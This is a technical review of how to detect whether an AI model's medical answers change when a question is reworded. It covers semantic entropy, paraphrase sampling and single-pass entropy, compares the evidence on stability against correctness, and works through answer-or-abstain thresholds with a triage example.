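Yes/no answers are easy to group, as long as "possibly" and "cannot determine" get groups of their own. Free text is harder because the same answer can take many forms. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the standard method. A small model trained to recognise entailment compares two answers, each with the question attached, and groups them together if each entails the other. The question is needed because "Paris" on its own entails nothing about the capital of France. When the researchers labelled 300 answers by hand, the method was right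 for 92.7% on a set of general-knowledge questions and 95.5% on a set of questions about short passages.

The entailment check can fail when two answers differ greatly in length. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) compared pairs of correct answers such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence saying the same thing. The entailment model gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29, so it would often treat them as different answers. A common alternative turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how close the lists are. This method had the opposite problem, giving a similarity of 0.91 to contradictory answers that differed only in the key fact.

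Hoche and colleagues then trained an encoder to recognise whether two answers to a question state the same fact. Using it in existing methods improved results in 120 of 126 comparisons. The best version's uncertainty estimates had a mean AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method. The encoder also processes each answer only once, whereas an entailment model may have to compare every pair.

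Hedged answers are especially hard to group by meaning. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that Claude 4.5 and human reviewers audited the groupings and found 94% correct. Most of the errors occurred when the entailment model separated answers that all conveyed a lack of knowledge, such as long refusals or replies beginning "I am not sure, but". Medical models often answer this way, so a check could count several versions of "I don't know" as different opinions.

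A general-purpose model can group the answers instead. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that a model judge and an entailment model agreed with human labels about equally well. Unlike an entailment model, a judge can follow clinical instructions. *Calibrated?* (2026) instructs its judge to group answers that share a diagnosis, a mechanism, a management plan, or a drug or drug class. It also notes that no single grouping is correct, since the right level of detail varies.

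The level of detail used to group answers should depend on what someone will do with them. Grouping two drugs of the same class is reasonable when the question is what kind of treatment to consider. It would be dangerous if the patient is allergic to one of them or the answers recommend different doses. A useful rule is to treat two answers as different whenever a clinician or patient would act differently on them.

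### Measuring disagreement

The simplest measure is whether any paraphrase flipped the answer. Another is the share of answers in the largest group. Entropy takes account of all the groups at once. If *p(c)* is the share of answers in group *c*, semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

Semantic entropy is zero when every answer means the same thing, and it rises as the answers spread over more groups, each with a different meaning. Kuhn and colleagues calculate a group's probability, *p(c)*, by adding up the probabilities that the model gives to the answers in that group. When a company doesn't disclose those probabilities, researchers count the answers in each group instead.

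Suppose five paraphrases ask for the most likely cause of a patient's chest pain, and the answers are "heart attack", "myocardial infarction", "MI", "This looks like a heart attack" and "gastric reflux". The first four mean the same thing, so the shares are 0.8 and 0.2:

$$SE = -(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.50$$

The unit is the nat, used with natural logarithms. Treating all five texts as different would give ln 5, or 1.61, and greatly exaggerate the disagreement. If the grouping model wrongly split off "MI", the result would be 0.95. Merging everything would give zero and hide the reflux answer. Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Embedding Semantic Entropy* that splitting paraphrases overstates uncertainty and merging different meanings understates it.

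Small samples also make the usual entropy estimates too low, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the true entropy is 0.33. With five sampled answers, the estimate averages about 0.22, because all five often agree.

The choice of formula matters too. Srivastava, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination*, built a diagnostic system that samples five sets of possible diagnoses and sends a case for closer review if their entropy exceeds 0.5. They divide the entropy by its highest possible value for the number of groups found, so the score runs from 0 to 1. The chest-pain example would score 0.72, so the system would flag it.

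But the formula pools every diagnosis from every sample. If all five samples list the same three diagnoses, each diagnosis makes up a third of the total and the score is 1, the maximum, even though the samples agree completely. The formula works as intended only when each sample gives one diagnosis. The system also samples from the same conversation each time, so it doesn't test whether the answer would change if the patient used different words.

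With several runs of each wording, the checker can separate the effect of wording from sampling variation. The calculation takes the entropy of all the answers together and subtracts the average entropy within each wording:

$$I = H(\text{all answers}) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(\text{answers to wording } i)$$

Here *k* is the number of wordings, each with the same number of runs. Suppose one wording yields yes five times out of five, and another yields yes once and no four times. The total entropy is 0.67 and the average within each wording is 0.25, which leaves 0.42 for the effect of wording. If one wording instead yields three yes and two no, and the other yields two yes and three no, the total is slightly higher, at 0.69, but wording accounts for only 0.02. Small samples tend to push the wording figure above zero even when wording has no effect, so a good baseline is the figure obtained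 by splitting repeated runs of a single wording into two groups.

Averages can also hide a rare but serious change in the answer. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* shows that a model's average sensitivity to rewording is generally a lower bound on its sensitivity to the worst rewording. If one paraphrase in 20 leads the model to advise against going to hospital, entropy will be low, but the checker should still report that answer.

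### Where paraphrase sampling came from

Researchers first used repeated answers mainly to estimate whether a model was likely to be wrong. SPUQ, short for "sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification", added rewording because a confidently wrong model often repeats its mistake. Gao and colleagues give the example of asking GPT-3 "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" The model gave "no" a 92% probability, although Jay-Z is much older. At that probability, five repeated samples would all be "no" about 66% of the time. Across four paraphrases of the question, GPT-3 answered "yes" twice and "no" twice.

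SPUQ turns such results into a confidence score:

$$c = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s(y_0, y_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The function *s* measures how similar the original answer *y₀* is to the answer for paraphrase *i*, and *wᵢ* measures how similar the paraphrase is to the original question. The weights reduce the effect of a bad paraphrase. In the Jay-Z example, two of the four answers match the original, so the confidence falls from 92% to about 50%.

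Two of those four paraphrases change the question slightly, since they begin "Is it likely that" and "Is it possible that". Another only moves "Before Kendrick Lamar" to the front of the sentence, so the model's flip to "yes", with 94% probability, is clearly due to wording.

SPUQ reduced calibration error by an average of 50% compared with the alternatives across five models, including GPT-4. Some of the gain came from raising the temperature, which the method often combines with paraphrasing. So a high SPUQ score is good evidence that an answer is stable, but a low score doesn't show whether wording or random sampling caused the disagreement.

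Yang and colleagues used greedy decoding, so that only the wording could change the answer. They asked Llama 2 and Mistral 7B ten versions of each multiple-choice science question, with changes ranging from swapping in synonyms to adding detail. They measured a model's confidence as the share of versions that produced its most common answer.

They also explain why this share can approximate a probability that the company hides. Suppose a question has an average yes-minus-no score *m*, and each rewording adds a random shift. The model answers yes whenever the total is above zero. If the shifts follow a standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, this happens with probability

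$$P(\text{shift} > -m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

The same formula converts the score into the model's own probability of yes. With a score of 0.3, about 57% of paraphrases would yield yes, matching the 57% probability for a single prompt. The measured shifts often had a distribution close to logistic.

On the harder set of questions, expanded versions raised Mistral 7B's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones to 0.85, from 0.74 for the model's own probabilities, but accuracy fell from 74% to 60%. The Brier score, which combines accuracy and calibration, was almost the same for both methods. Yang and colleagues suggest that some rewordings may have completely destroyed the question's meaning. This is why rewordings should be checked for equivalence before the model answers them.

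### Entropy from a single pass

If paraphrases mostly act as random shifts in the score, an outsider who can read that score may not need the paraphrases. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested this idea on yes/no questions about chest X-rays. They read the probability of yes, *p*, from one run of the model and calculated the predictive entropy:

$$H = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

A yes/no score of 0.3 gives an entropy of 0.68, close to the maximum of 0.69, while a score of 3 gives 0.19. Ranking answers from highest to lowest entropy therefore gives the same order as ranking them from narrowest to widest decision margin.

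The main model, an adapted MedGemma 4B, had been trained to answer paraphrases consistently. Each of the 861 Spanish X-ray questions had about five paraphrases. For 114 questions (13%), at least one paraphrase flipped the answer, compared with 74% for the model without this training. The AUROC for predicting these flips was 0.82 (95% interval 0.78 to 0.86). Excluding rewordings that changed or reversed the question made almost no difference. The AUROC was similar on 196 questions about American X-rays (0.82), across five separately trained versions (0.83), and on a second model, LLaVA-Rad 7B (0.83).

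The same score also flagged errors. When the model answered only 80% of the questions, its error rate fell from 8.6% to 3.3% and the share of answers that flipped fell from 12.1% to 5.7%. These figures imply that about 39 of the 104 flips counted under the strictest definition were still among the answers it gave. In one test, a stricter threshold lowered errors to 0.6% and flips to 1.6%, but the model then answered only 21% of the questions.

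Methods that need more computation did no better on the Spanish X-rays. Running the model ten times with small random changes to its added weights gave an AUROC of 0.856 for detecting errors, about the same as the 0.862 from a single run. Averaging the five trained versions gave 0.751, partly because some of them worked poorly on images from a new hospital. On the American X-rays, which came from the same source as the training data, averaging the five versions worked best.

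A high AUROC for predicting flips doesn't make a model useful to a radiologist. LLaVA-Rad without extra training rarely flipped on the Spanish questions, and entropy picked out the few flips with an AUROC of 0.95. But the model answered yes to 89.6% of those questions, so it nearly always found disease.

The study tested two small models on yes/no questions about one type of image, using paraphrases written by a language model. Like the decision margin, single-pass entropy requires the model's probabilities and doesn't suit long answers. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest semantic entropy for free text but did not test it.

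Single-pass entropy will also miss an answer that looks confident under one wording and flips under another. In the Jay-Z example, GPT-3, an old model, gave "no" a 92% probability, for an entropy of only 0.28. Moving one phrase shifted the yes/no score by about 5, far more than the narrow margins that entropy detects well.

Hospitals would need to set the threshold using their own data, as Sadanandan and Behzadan advise, and those data should include the way local users write. In *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) found that paraphrases can change confidence considerably even under conformal prediction, a method that guarantees how often its set of possible answers will include the right one. They address this by combining predictions across several paraphrases. If the new questions are paraphrased but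 those used to set the threshold are not, the guarantee needs an extra assumption about how the paraphrases are produced.

### How the checks compare

The table compares what each check detects, what it misses and how much work it takes. It assumes five answers per question, except for single-pass entropy.

| Check | What it detects | What it can miss | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Different answers to the same prompt | An answer that is stable under each wording but differs between them | Four more answers |
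| Semantic entropy | The same, for free text | The same, plus errors in grouping | Four more answers and up to ten pairs to compare |
| Paraphrase sampling | Different answers to different wordings | Flips caused by wordings that nobody tried | Writing and checking paraphrases, four more answers, and grouping |
| Single-pass entropy | A narrow margin between yes and no | Confident answers that flip, and most free text | Almost none, if probabilities are available |

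The computation needed to compare answers depends on their length. Comparing two short answers with a small entailment model takes little computation relative to generating them, according to Kuhn and colleagues. Larger samples require many more comparisons, since ten answers make 45 pairs. *HEDGE* (2025), a study of image questions, notes that embeddings scale better because the encoder has to process each answer only once.

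In the most recent broad comparison, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (June 2026), Wang and Zhang tested 24 methods that don't need access to a model's probabilities. They used four models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and 500 questions from each of four general datasets. The figures are average AUROCs for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. A dash means they did not test the method in that format.

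| Method | How it works | Open questions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerConf | Asks for more cautious and more confident answers and compares them | 0.826 | 0.765 |
| VPD, sampled | Has the model list possible answers with probabilities, five times | 0.825 | 0.844 |
| DiNCo | Compares confidence in the answer with confidence in its rivals | 0.817 | – |
| SelfCheck | Looks for contradictions between the answer and repeated samples | 0.783 | – |
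| SPUQ | Compares answers across paraphrases | 0.776 | – |
| VPD, single | Has the model list possible answers with probabilities, once | 0.771 | 0.795 |
| Semantic entropy | Groups repeated answers by meaning | 0.761 | 0.692 |
| T3 | Has the model argue for every option before judging | – | 0.858 |
| UF | Combines entropy with how firmly the model keeps to an option | – | 0.856 |

Newer methods predict errors better than both semantic entropy and SPUQ. Asking a model once for a list of possible answers with probabilities did about as well as comparing its answers to five wordings of the question. A product that only needs to warn of likely errors may therefore not need paraphrases.

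The ranking doesn't show which method is best at finding flips, because Wang and Zhang scored correctness. None of the datasets was medical. SPUQ's score may also understate the value of paraphrasing, because Wang and Zhang's version compared answers using embeddings, which generally did worse than entailment in the same tests.

Results also differ between models. On GPT-5-mini, SPUQ averaged 0.769 over the three open datasets, and semantic entropy averaged 0.717. The two sampling methods that used paraphrases had the highest averages of the eleven tested on that model. On the other three models, SPUQ's advantage over semantic entropy was at most about 0.01. Paraphrasing may help more with some models than with others, so a developer would have to test it on the model used in the product.

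### How many flips a small check misses

Suppose 10% of all the ways to word a question would flip the answer. Each randomly chosen paraphrase has a 90% chance of missing the problem, so the chance that five independent paraphrases all miss it is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

If 10% of wordings flip the answer, a check with five paraphrases would miss the problem 59% of the time. Catching it with 95% probability takes 29 paraphrases, the smallest number *n* for which 0.9ⁿ is below 0.05. If a quarter of wordings flip the answer, five paraphrases miss the problem 24% of the time, and 11 are enough to reach 95%. If only 5% do, five miss it 77% of the time, and reaching 95% takes 59.

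Getting the same answer to the original question and five paraphrases is weak evidence that the answer is stable. Even if 45% of wordings flipped the answer, all five paraphrases would still agree with the original about 5% of the time.

Five paraphrases can be enough to compare two models on a thousand questions but too few to reassure one patient. In early studies, Gao and colleagues found that the benefit of more paraphrases levelled off at about five, and Yang and colleagues got their best Brier scores with about the same number. Both studies measured how well confidence matched accuracy across many questions, where errors on individual questions partly cancel out.

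These calculations also assume that the paraphrases are independent, but paraphrases from one model are not. A model tends to reuse the same vocabulary and sentence patterns, so its tenth paraphrase may add little to the first five. Suppose that for half of the questions the model never writes wording that causes a flip, and for the other half 20% of its paraphrases cause one. The average is still 10%, but five paraphrases now miss the problem 66% of the time, and even a thousand would miss it for half of the questions.

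Using several models, asking for different styles, and including real users' messages would each make the paraphrases more varied. Sadanandan and Behzadan leave independently written human paraphrases for future work, so their 13% counts only questions whose answers flipped under a few model-written rewordings. The share of questions whose answers would flip under at least one real user's wording is probably higher.

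## What agreement across wordings says about correctness

A paraphrase check shows whether an answer depends on wording. Using the result to judge correctness requires inferring either that an answer that changes is probably wrong or that an answer that stays the same is probably right. Each inference needs its own evidence.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time under each of two wordings. Its answers can differ only when at least one of them is wrong, so they can differ on at most 20% of questions. A highly accurate model must therefore be fairly stable, but a model that always answers "no" is perfectly stable and can still be wrong on many questions.

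### Unstable answers

When a model answers yes to one wording of a yes/no question and no to another wording that means the same thing, one answer is right and the other is wrong. The user may have received the right one.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens, using 13 models and four sets of general questions. SimpleQA has short factual questions, TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, and the other two sets are maths problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks removed those that changed the meaning. Human annotators agreed with the checks on 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs. The models ran without random sampling.

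Up to 47% of the paraphrase sets produced conflicting results. Small models had the highest rates, while GPT-4.1's ranged from 8% on the harder maths set to 30% on SimpleQA. On the factual sets, "conflicting" means that the answers to a paraphrase set included more than one of these outcomes: correct, incorrect or declined.

In the original wording, GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly. Results varied across wordings for 22.7% of those questions and for 54.2% of the rest. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an unstable answer was right:

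$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{unstable}) = \frac{0.763 \times 0.227}{0.763 \times 0.227 + 0.237 \times 0.542} \approx 0.57$$

GPT-4.1's unstable answers were therefore right more than half the time. The figures below come from the same calculation for other models, all on TruthfulQA in its original wording.

| Model | Right overall | Right when unstable | Right when stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29% | 32% | 26% |
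| GPT-3.5 | 52% | 51% | 54% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 65% | 59% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 57% | 84% |
| Qwen 3 32B, with reasoning | 82% | 56% | 89% |

For the two weakest models, stability had almost no relation to correctness. For the two strongest, unstable answers were about three to four times as likely to fail as stable ones. Even for those two, it is accurate to call an unstable answer "more likely to be wrong than usual" but too strong to call it "probably wrong".

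The table probably understates what a real check could do. A model that declines a question under every wording counts as stable but not right, even though it has made no false statement. Llama 3 8B declined 42% of the original questions. Faghih and colleagues also gave all incorrect answers the same label, whereas a real check would detect when a model gave two different wrong answers.

### Consistently wrong answers

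The clearest medical evidence against trusting stable answers comes from *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, March 2026). Hariprasad tested five small models at temperature 0 on 200 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam. Each question came in five styles: the original, a formal version, a plain-language version, a version with minimal framing, and one that told the model to answer as a physician.

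Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, chose the same option under all five styles on 127 questions and was right on 50 of them (39%). On the 73 questions where its answers varied, Hariprasad scored the most common answer, which was right about 41% of the time. A doctor would therefore have gained nothing by trusting Gemma 2 more when it gave the same answer five times.

Hariprasad suggests, without having tested it, that Gemma 2 may have picked up fixed biases, such as favouring certain option positions, from the larger model it was trained to imitate. Such a bias would look like perfect consistency as long as the options stayed in the same order.

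Among the study's four models trained to follow instructions, the most consistent on MedQA was also the least accurate. Hariprasad concludes that consistency and accuracy are independent, but that goes too far for stronger models. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave six models 150 MedQA questions with three paraphrases each. OpenBioLLM-8B was 55% accurate and kept its answer on 49% of paraphrases, while MedGemma 27B was 87% accurate and kept its answer on 90%. The other four models fell in between, and stability rose with accuracy apart from one tie. The bound on disagreement predicts this, since an accurate model can't change its answer often.

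How far to trust a stable answer thus depends heavily on the model. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*, each model answered the same 237 exam questions twice. DeepSeek V3 repeated its answer on 206 questions and was right on 192 of those, or 93%. GPT-4o repeated its answer on 166 and was right on 142, or 86%. Both rates are far above Gemma 2's 39%, but they come from repeating identical questions, so they show nothing about paraphrases.

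*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer across random samples, stay as common or become more common as models grow. If other kinds of error become rarer, consistent ones will make up a growing share of all errors. Four standard error-detection methods did poorly on consistent errors. Detection improved when the researchers added a probe that draws on a second model, which may not share the first one's mistakes.

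A model can also give stable answers for reasons other than medical knowledge. MedGemma 27B kept most of its answers when Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-ray with a grey rectangle. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), extra training cut a model's flip rate from 14.6% to 4.4% of 158 questions, but its accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%.

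A model's explanation may not show a doctor whether a stable answer is well founded. Bolla and colleagues tested explanations by removing each clinical concept that a model had cited and asking the question again. Only 23% of the removals changed the answer. The more consistently a model answered a question when it was repeated, the less likely the removals were to change its answer (a correlation of −0.47). They take this as a sign that stable answers may rest on shortcuts.

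A typical exam case contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so a sound answer should often stay the same when one is removed. Unstable answers also change more easily after any edit, even an irrelevant one. So the experiment is weak evidence that stable answers have worse reasoning, though it is good evidence that a cited concept may not have mattered to the answer.

### Consistency between writing and judging

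Another kind of consistency has an even less reassuring link with medical errors. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) studied ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In each test, a model produces something with a stated property, then judges or uses it in a separate request. For example, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then tries to answer its own version. It is consistent if it picks "none of the above".

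Whether a model accepts its own work is a separate question from whether its answers stay the same under paraphrase. A model could give the same diagnosis under every wording and still reject an example it had just written. It could also accept all of its own work but change its diagnosis whenever a user rephrased the question.

Mancoridis and Hitzig averaged 12 such tests into a score *C*, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then measured how often each model repeated mistakes from a collection that physicians had confirmed as genuine. Their main analysis predicts the rate of these mistakes, *Y*, from the consistency score and from accuracy on MedQA, *A*, for each model and medical concept:

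$$\ln\frac{E[Y]}{1-E[Y]} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A + \beta_2 C$$

The estimate for β₂ was 1.116, so at the same exam accuracy, a consistency score 0.1 higher was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a known mistake. The association was statistically significant (p = 0.036) after accounting for similarity among results from the same model or concept.

The result comes from comparing only ten models. Within a single model, the concepts it handled more consistently were not measurably more prone to mistakes (p = 0.66), so the score can't help a doctor decide which of a model's answers to believe.

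The link may also reflect lenient judging, since it became much weaker when Mancoridis and Hitzig left out one test, which checks whether a model will write an answer with incomplete reasoning and then accept it. A model that approves incomplete reasoning could easily leave out a safety warning, which is one of the mistakes in the collection. Mancoridis and Hitzig also note that they could not fully separate consistency from a general tendency to say yes. In a medical product, a model's approval of its own answer is therefore poor evidence that the answer is right.

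### Confident errors

Other studies have tested whether measures of uncertainty, including agreement between repeated answers, reveal when a medical model is wrong. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, June 2026) compared eight such measures on 12 models that read images. The test had 1,680 multiple-choice questions about eight types of image, including MRI scans, skin photographs and tissue slides. The models got between 34% and 47% of them right.

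Agreement across ten sampled answers was a poor guide to correctness. Its AUROC ranged from 0.51 for MedGemma 4B, barely better than guessing, to 0.66 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. MedGemma 4B was right 37% of the time, yet its calibration error of 59 points implies that its ten answers agreed about 97% of the time on average. For most models, the best measure was the probability of the chosen option's letter, but its AUROC was still at most 0.72.

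The uncertainty measures best separated Qwen2.5-VL-72B's right answers from its wrong ones on MRI questions, where they were least needed because the model got 69% right. On tissue slides and endoscopy images, where it got about a third right, none of the measures gave a useful signal.

Fazla and colleagues then replaced the correct option with "None of the options is correct", which became the right answer. A doctor creates a similar situation by giving a model a list of possible diagnoses that omits the real one. Accuracy fell by 12 to 33 points, but average uncertainty rarely rose to match and sometimes fell. The models mostly chose a wrong option with about as much confidence as before.

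Among questions a model first got right, its uncertainty gave some warning of which answers would become wrong. The probability of the chosen letter predicted these changes with an AUROC of 0.63 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.65 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The AUROCs rose to 0.77 and 0.80 when the researchers added the "none" option but kept the correct one. Fazla and colleagues call the signal reliable in their abstract, but in their results section they warn against using it to predict individual flips, and an AUROC of 0.65 supports that caution.

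Abstaining when uncertainty is high can also have limited safety benefits, because some wrong answers have low uncertainty. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They found many wrong answers with a semantic entropy of almost zero, because the model had given the same wrong answer in every sample.

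Suppose 60 of 100 answers have zero entropy and 12 of those 60 are wrong. A system that answers only those 60 questions is still wrong 20% of the time. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because all 60 have the same score. In one of the experiments, on biomedical questions, filtering by entropy could not bring Ministral 8B's error rate below 15% unless the model abstained on nearly everything. The single-pass entropy study of chest X-rays reached much lower error rates, perhaps because probabilities are rarely exactly tied. This limit therefore depends on the model and the measure.

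Phillips and colleagues got better results by adding a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether the answer will be correct. The probe gave different scores to answers that all had zero entropy. But it needs access to the model's internals and a set of questions with known answers, and its benefit was least clear on the hardest medical set.

A detail that should not matter can also make a model wrong without making it less confident. In April 2026, *Calibrated?* tested nine models on 2,364 MedQA questions after adding a sentence about the patient's sexual orientation or religion. When the sentence said the patient "identifies as homosexual", GPT-4.1-mini's error rate rose from 21.6% to 24.6%, while its average confidence stayed at about 91%. Most of the other models became less confident, but usually not by enough to stay as well calibrated as before.

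GPT-5.1 was the most accurate of the nine models, and its accuracy fell by only 1.4 points on the multiple-choice version but by 3.8 on open-ended questions. In one case, it correctly attributed a patient's kidney failure to liver cirrhosis. When the case included the sentence about sexual orientation, the model attributed the kidney failure to HIV with high confidence, although nothing in the case description supported that.

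A paraphrase check would probably miss this error, because paraphrases don't add or remove information. Every faithful rewording of the longer question would keep the sentence about sexual orientation, so the model could give HIV as the cause in all of them. Finding this kind of error requires removing or changing the detail and checking whether the answer changes.

### Taking the majority answer

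A system that has collected answers to several wordings could return the most common one. Whether this helps depends on how often the model answers that question correctly across wordings. Suppose each wording of a yes/no question gives the right answer with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The majority of five is then right 68% of the time. If the probability is 0.4, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Voting makes the system more likely to return the answer the model usually gives, whether or not it is right, and it can't correct an answer that is wrong under every wording.

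Faghih and colleagues tested 52 combinations of a model and a question set. The majority answer was more accurate than the answer to the original wording by over one point in five combinations and less accurate by over one point in 27. In the other 20, the difference was no more than one point.

Accuracy changed little, even though voting changed many individual answers. In one case, the majority answer differed from the original on 23% of questions, yet accuracy stayed the same. With GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, voting corrected 13.5% of the incorrect original answers and overturned 5.8% of the correct ones. Accuracy still fell by 1.2 points, because about three times as many original answers were correct as incorrect.

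However, the original wording may be an unfair standard, because it comes from a published test that the model may have seen in training, and a real user would phrase the question in their own way. Voting raised GPT-4.1's accuracy above its average across wordings on all four sets, by 0.4 to 3.9 points. On TruthfulQA, as the arithmetic predicts, voting helped all eight models that got more than 40% of the original questions right and hurt all five that got fewer right.

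Bad paraphrases also make voting less accurate. In a separate analysis of 15 models on the easier maths set, voting lowered accuracy by more than a point for eight models and raised it by more than a point for one. When GPT-5 also had to approve each paraphrase, accuracy fell by that much for two models and rose by that much for five. A medical system that votes across unchecked rewordings could therefore replace a correct answer to the user's question with the answer to a slightly different one.

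Picking out the right answer from those given to different wordings could in principle raise accuracy further. GPT-4.1 was right under at least one wording for 85.7% of the TruthfulQA questions, but under all of them for only 58.5%. On SimpleQA the figures were 49.2% and 25.0%. Faghih and colleagues argue that one right answer is strong evidence that the model has the knowledge, because it is hard to guess a fact in free text. This argument doesn't apply to multiple choice, where someone guessing at random among four options would be right at least once in eight tries 90% of the time. Even with free text, the system has to work out which of the conflicting answers is right.

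Faghih and colleagues also tried self-paraphrasing, in which the model writes several versions of the question and then uses all of them to give one answer. They tested seven models on part of SimpleQA and report that six improved by giving more correct answers. The table shows results for four of the seven models before and after self-paraphrasing.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
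| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% |

Only GPT-4.1 gave more correct answers with almost no more incorrect ones. GPT-3.5 gave three more correct answers per hundred questions but 29 more incorrect ones, because it stopped declining questions it could not answer. In medicine, those added errors would far outweigh the gains. GPT-4o was the only model that did not improve by the paper's measure, but the share of its attempted answers that were correct rose from 45% to 49%.

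### What a check can justify

Doctors judge a diagnostic test by its likelihood ratio, which compares how often a result occurs in people with the disease and in people without it. The same idea works for a paraphrase check. The odds that an answer is right, given that it was stable, are

$$\text{odds after the check} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{stable} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{stable} \mid \text{not right})}$$

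For GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, the likelihood ratio for a stable answer is 0.773 / 0.458, or about 1.7. Doctors usually regard a ratio between 1 and 2 as barely informative. The ratio for an unstable answer is 0.227 / 0.542, or 0.42, which cuts the odds that the answer is correct by more than half. For Gemma 2 on MedQA, the ratio for a unanimous answer is 0.97, so unanimity should not raise trust in the answer.

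If a stronger medical model were right 95% of the time and GPT-4.1's ratios applied to it, a stable answer would be right about 97% of the time and an unstable one about 89%. Stability would lower the chance of an error only from 5% to 3%, while instability would raise it to 11%. That increase is a good reason to look again, though most unstable answers would still be right.

A hospital would need to measure these ratios for its own model, using questions with known answers. It would need to do this separately for each kind of question, because Fazla and colleagues' results show that a measure that works on MRI scans may fail on tissue slides. If the ratio for stable answers is close to 1, testing more paraphrases will not improve it, because a model that ignores the image or is misled by an irrelevant detail can give the same wrong answer under every wording.

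## Choosing whether to answer, hedge, ask or abstain

Suppose a system finds that its answer changes with the wording, and such answers have been right 89% of the time. Whether it should answer depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and what the user would do without an answer. An 89% chance of being right is probably enough for a question about when to take a vitamin, but not for one about whether a sudden headache needs an urgent scan.

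### The answering threshold

Let a correct answer be worth 1, a wrong answer cost *L*, and abstaining cost *a*. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and abstaining is worth −*a*. Answering is better when

$$p - (1-p)L > -a, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{L-a}{1+L}$$

If the penalty is 9 for a wrong answer and zero for abstaining, the threshold is 90%. If the penalty for abstaining rises to 2, the threshold falls to 70%. The 89% answer is just below the first threshold and well above the second. A hospital where a second reader is available within minutes might therefore want the system to withhold that answer, while someone with nobody else to ask would be better off hearing it.

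Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring rule for tests that makes the same trade-off. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Putting *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*) and *a* = 0 into the formula gives a threshold of exactly *t*:

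$$\frac{L}{1+L} = \frac{t/(1-t)}{1/(1-t)} = t$$

A threshold of 0.9 therefore corresponds to a penalty of 9, and a threshold of 0.75 to a penalty of 3 (the paper gives 2, apparently a slip). Ordinary accuracy scoring has no penalty for wrong answers, so its threshold is zero and guessing never scores worse than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

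Their rule sets no penalty for abstaining, which is reasonable in an exam but often not in a clinic. They also consider it impractical to match penalties to real harms, because the harm depends on the problem and the user. A hospital that knows where it will use a system can at least roughly estimate the harm from a wrong answer and the harm from abstaining. It also needs to estimate *p* from checked cases, because a model's stated confidence can be far too high.

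### A triage example

The formula treats all wrong answers as equally bad. In triage they rarely are, so it helps to work out the harm from each piece of advice separately. Suppose a patient describes chest discomfort, and the system gives the model five wordings of the question. The model answers "see a doctor tomorrow" to four and "go to emergency now" to one. Suppose also that the chance of an emergency is 0.2, and that we score the harm of a missed emergency as 100 and of a needless visit as 5.

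| Advice | If it is an emergency | If it is not | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| See a doctor tomorrow | 100 | 0 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 |
| Go to emergency now | 0 | 5 | 0.8 × 5 = 4 |

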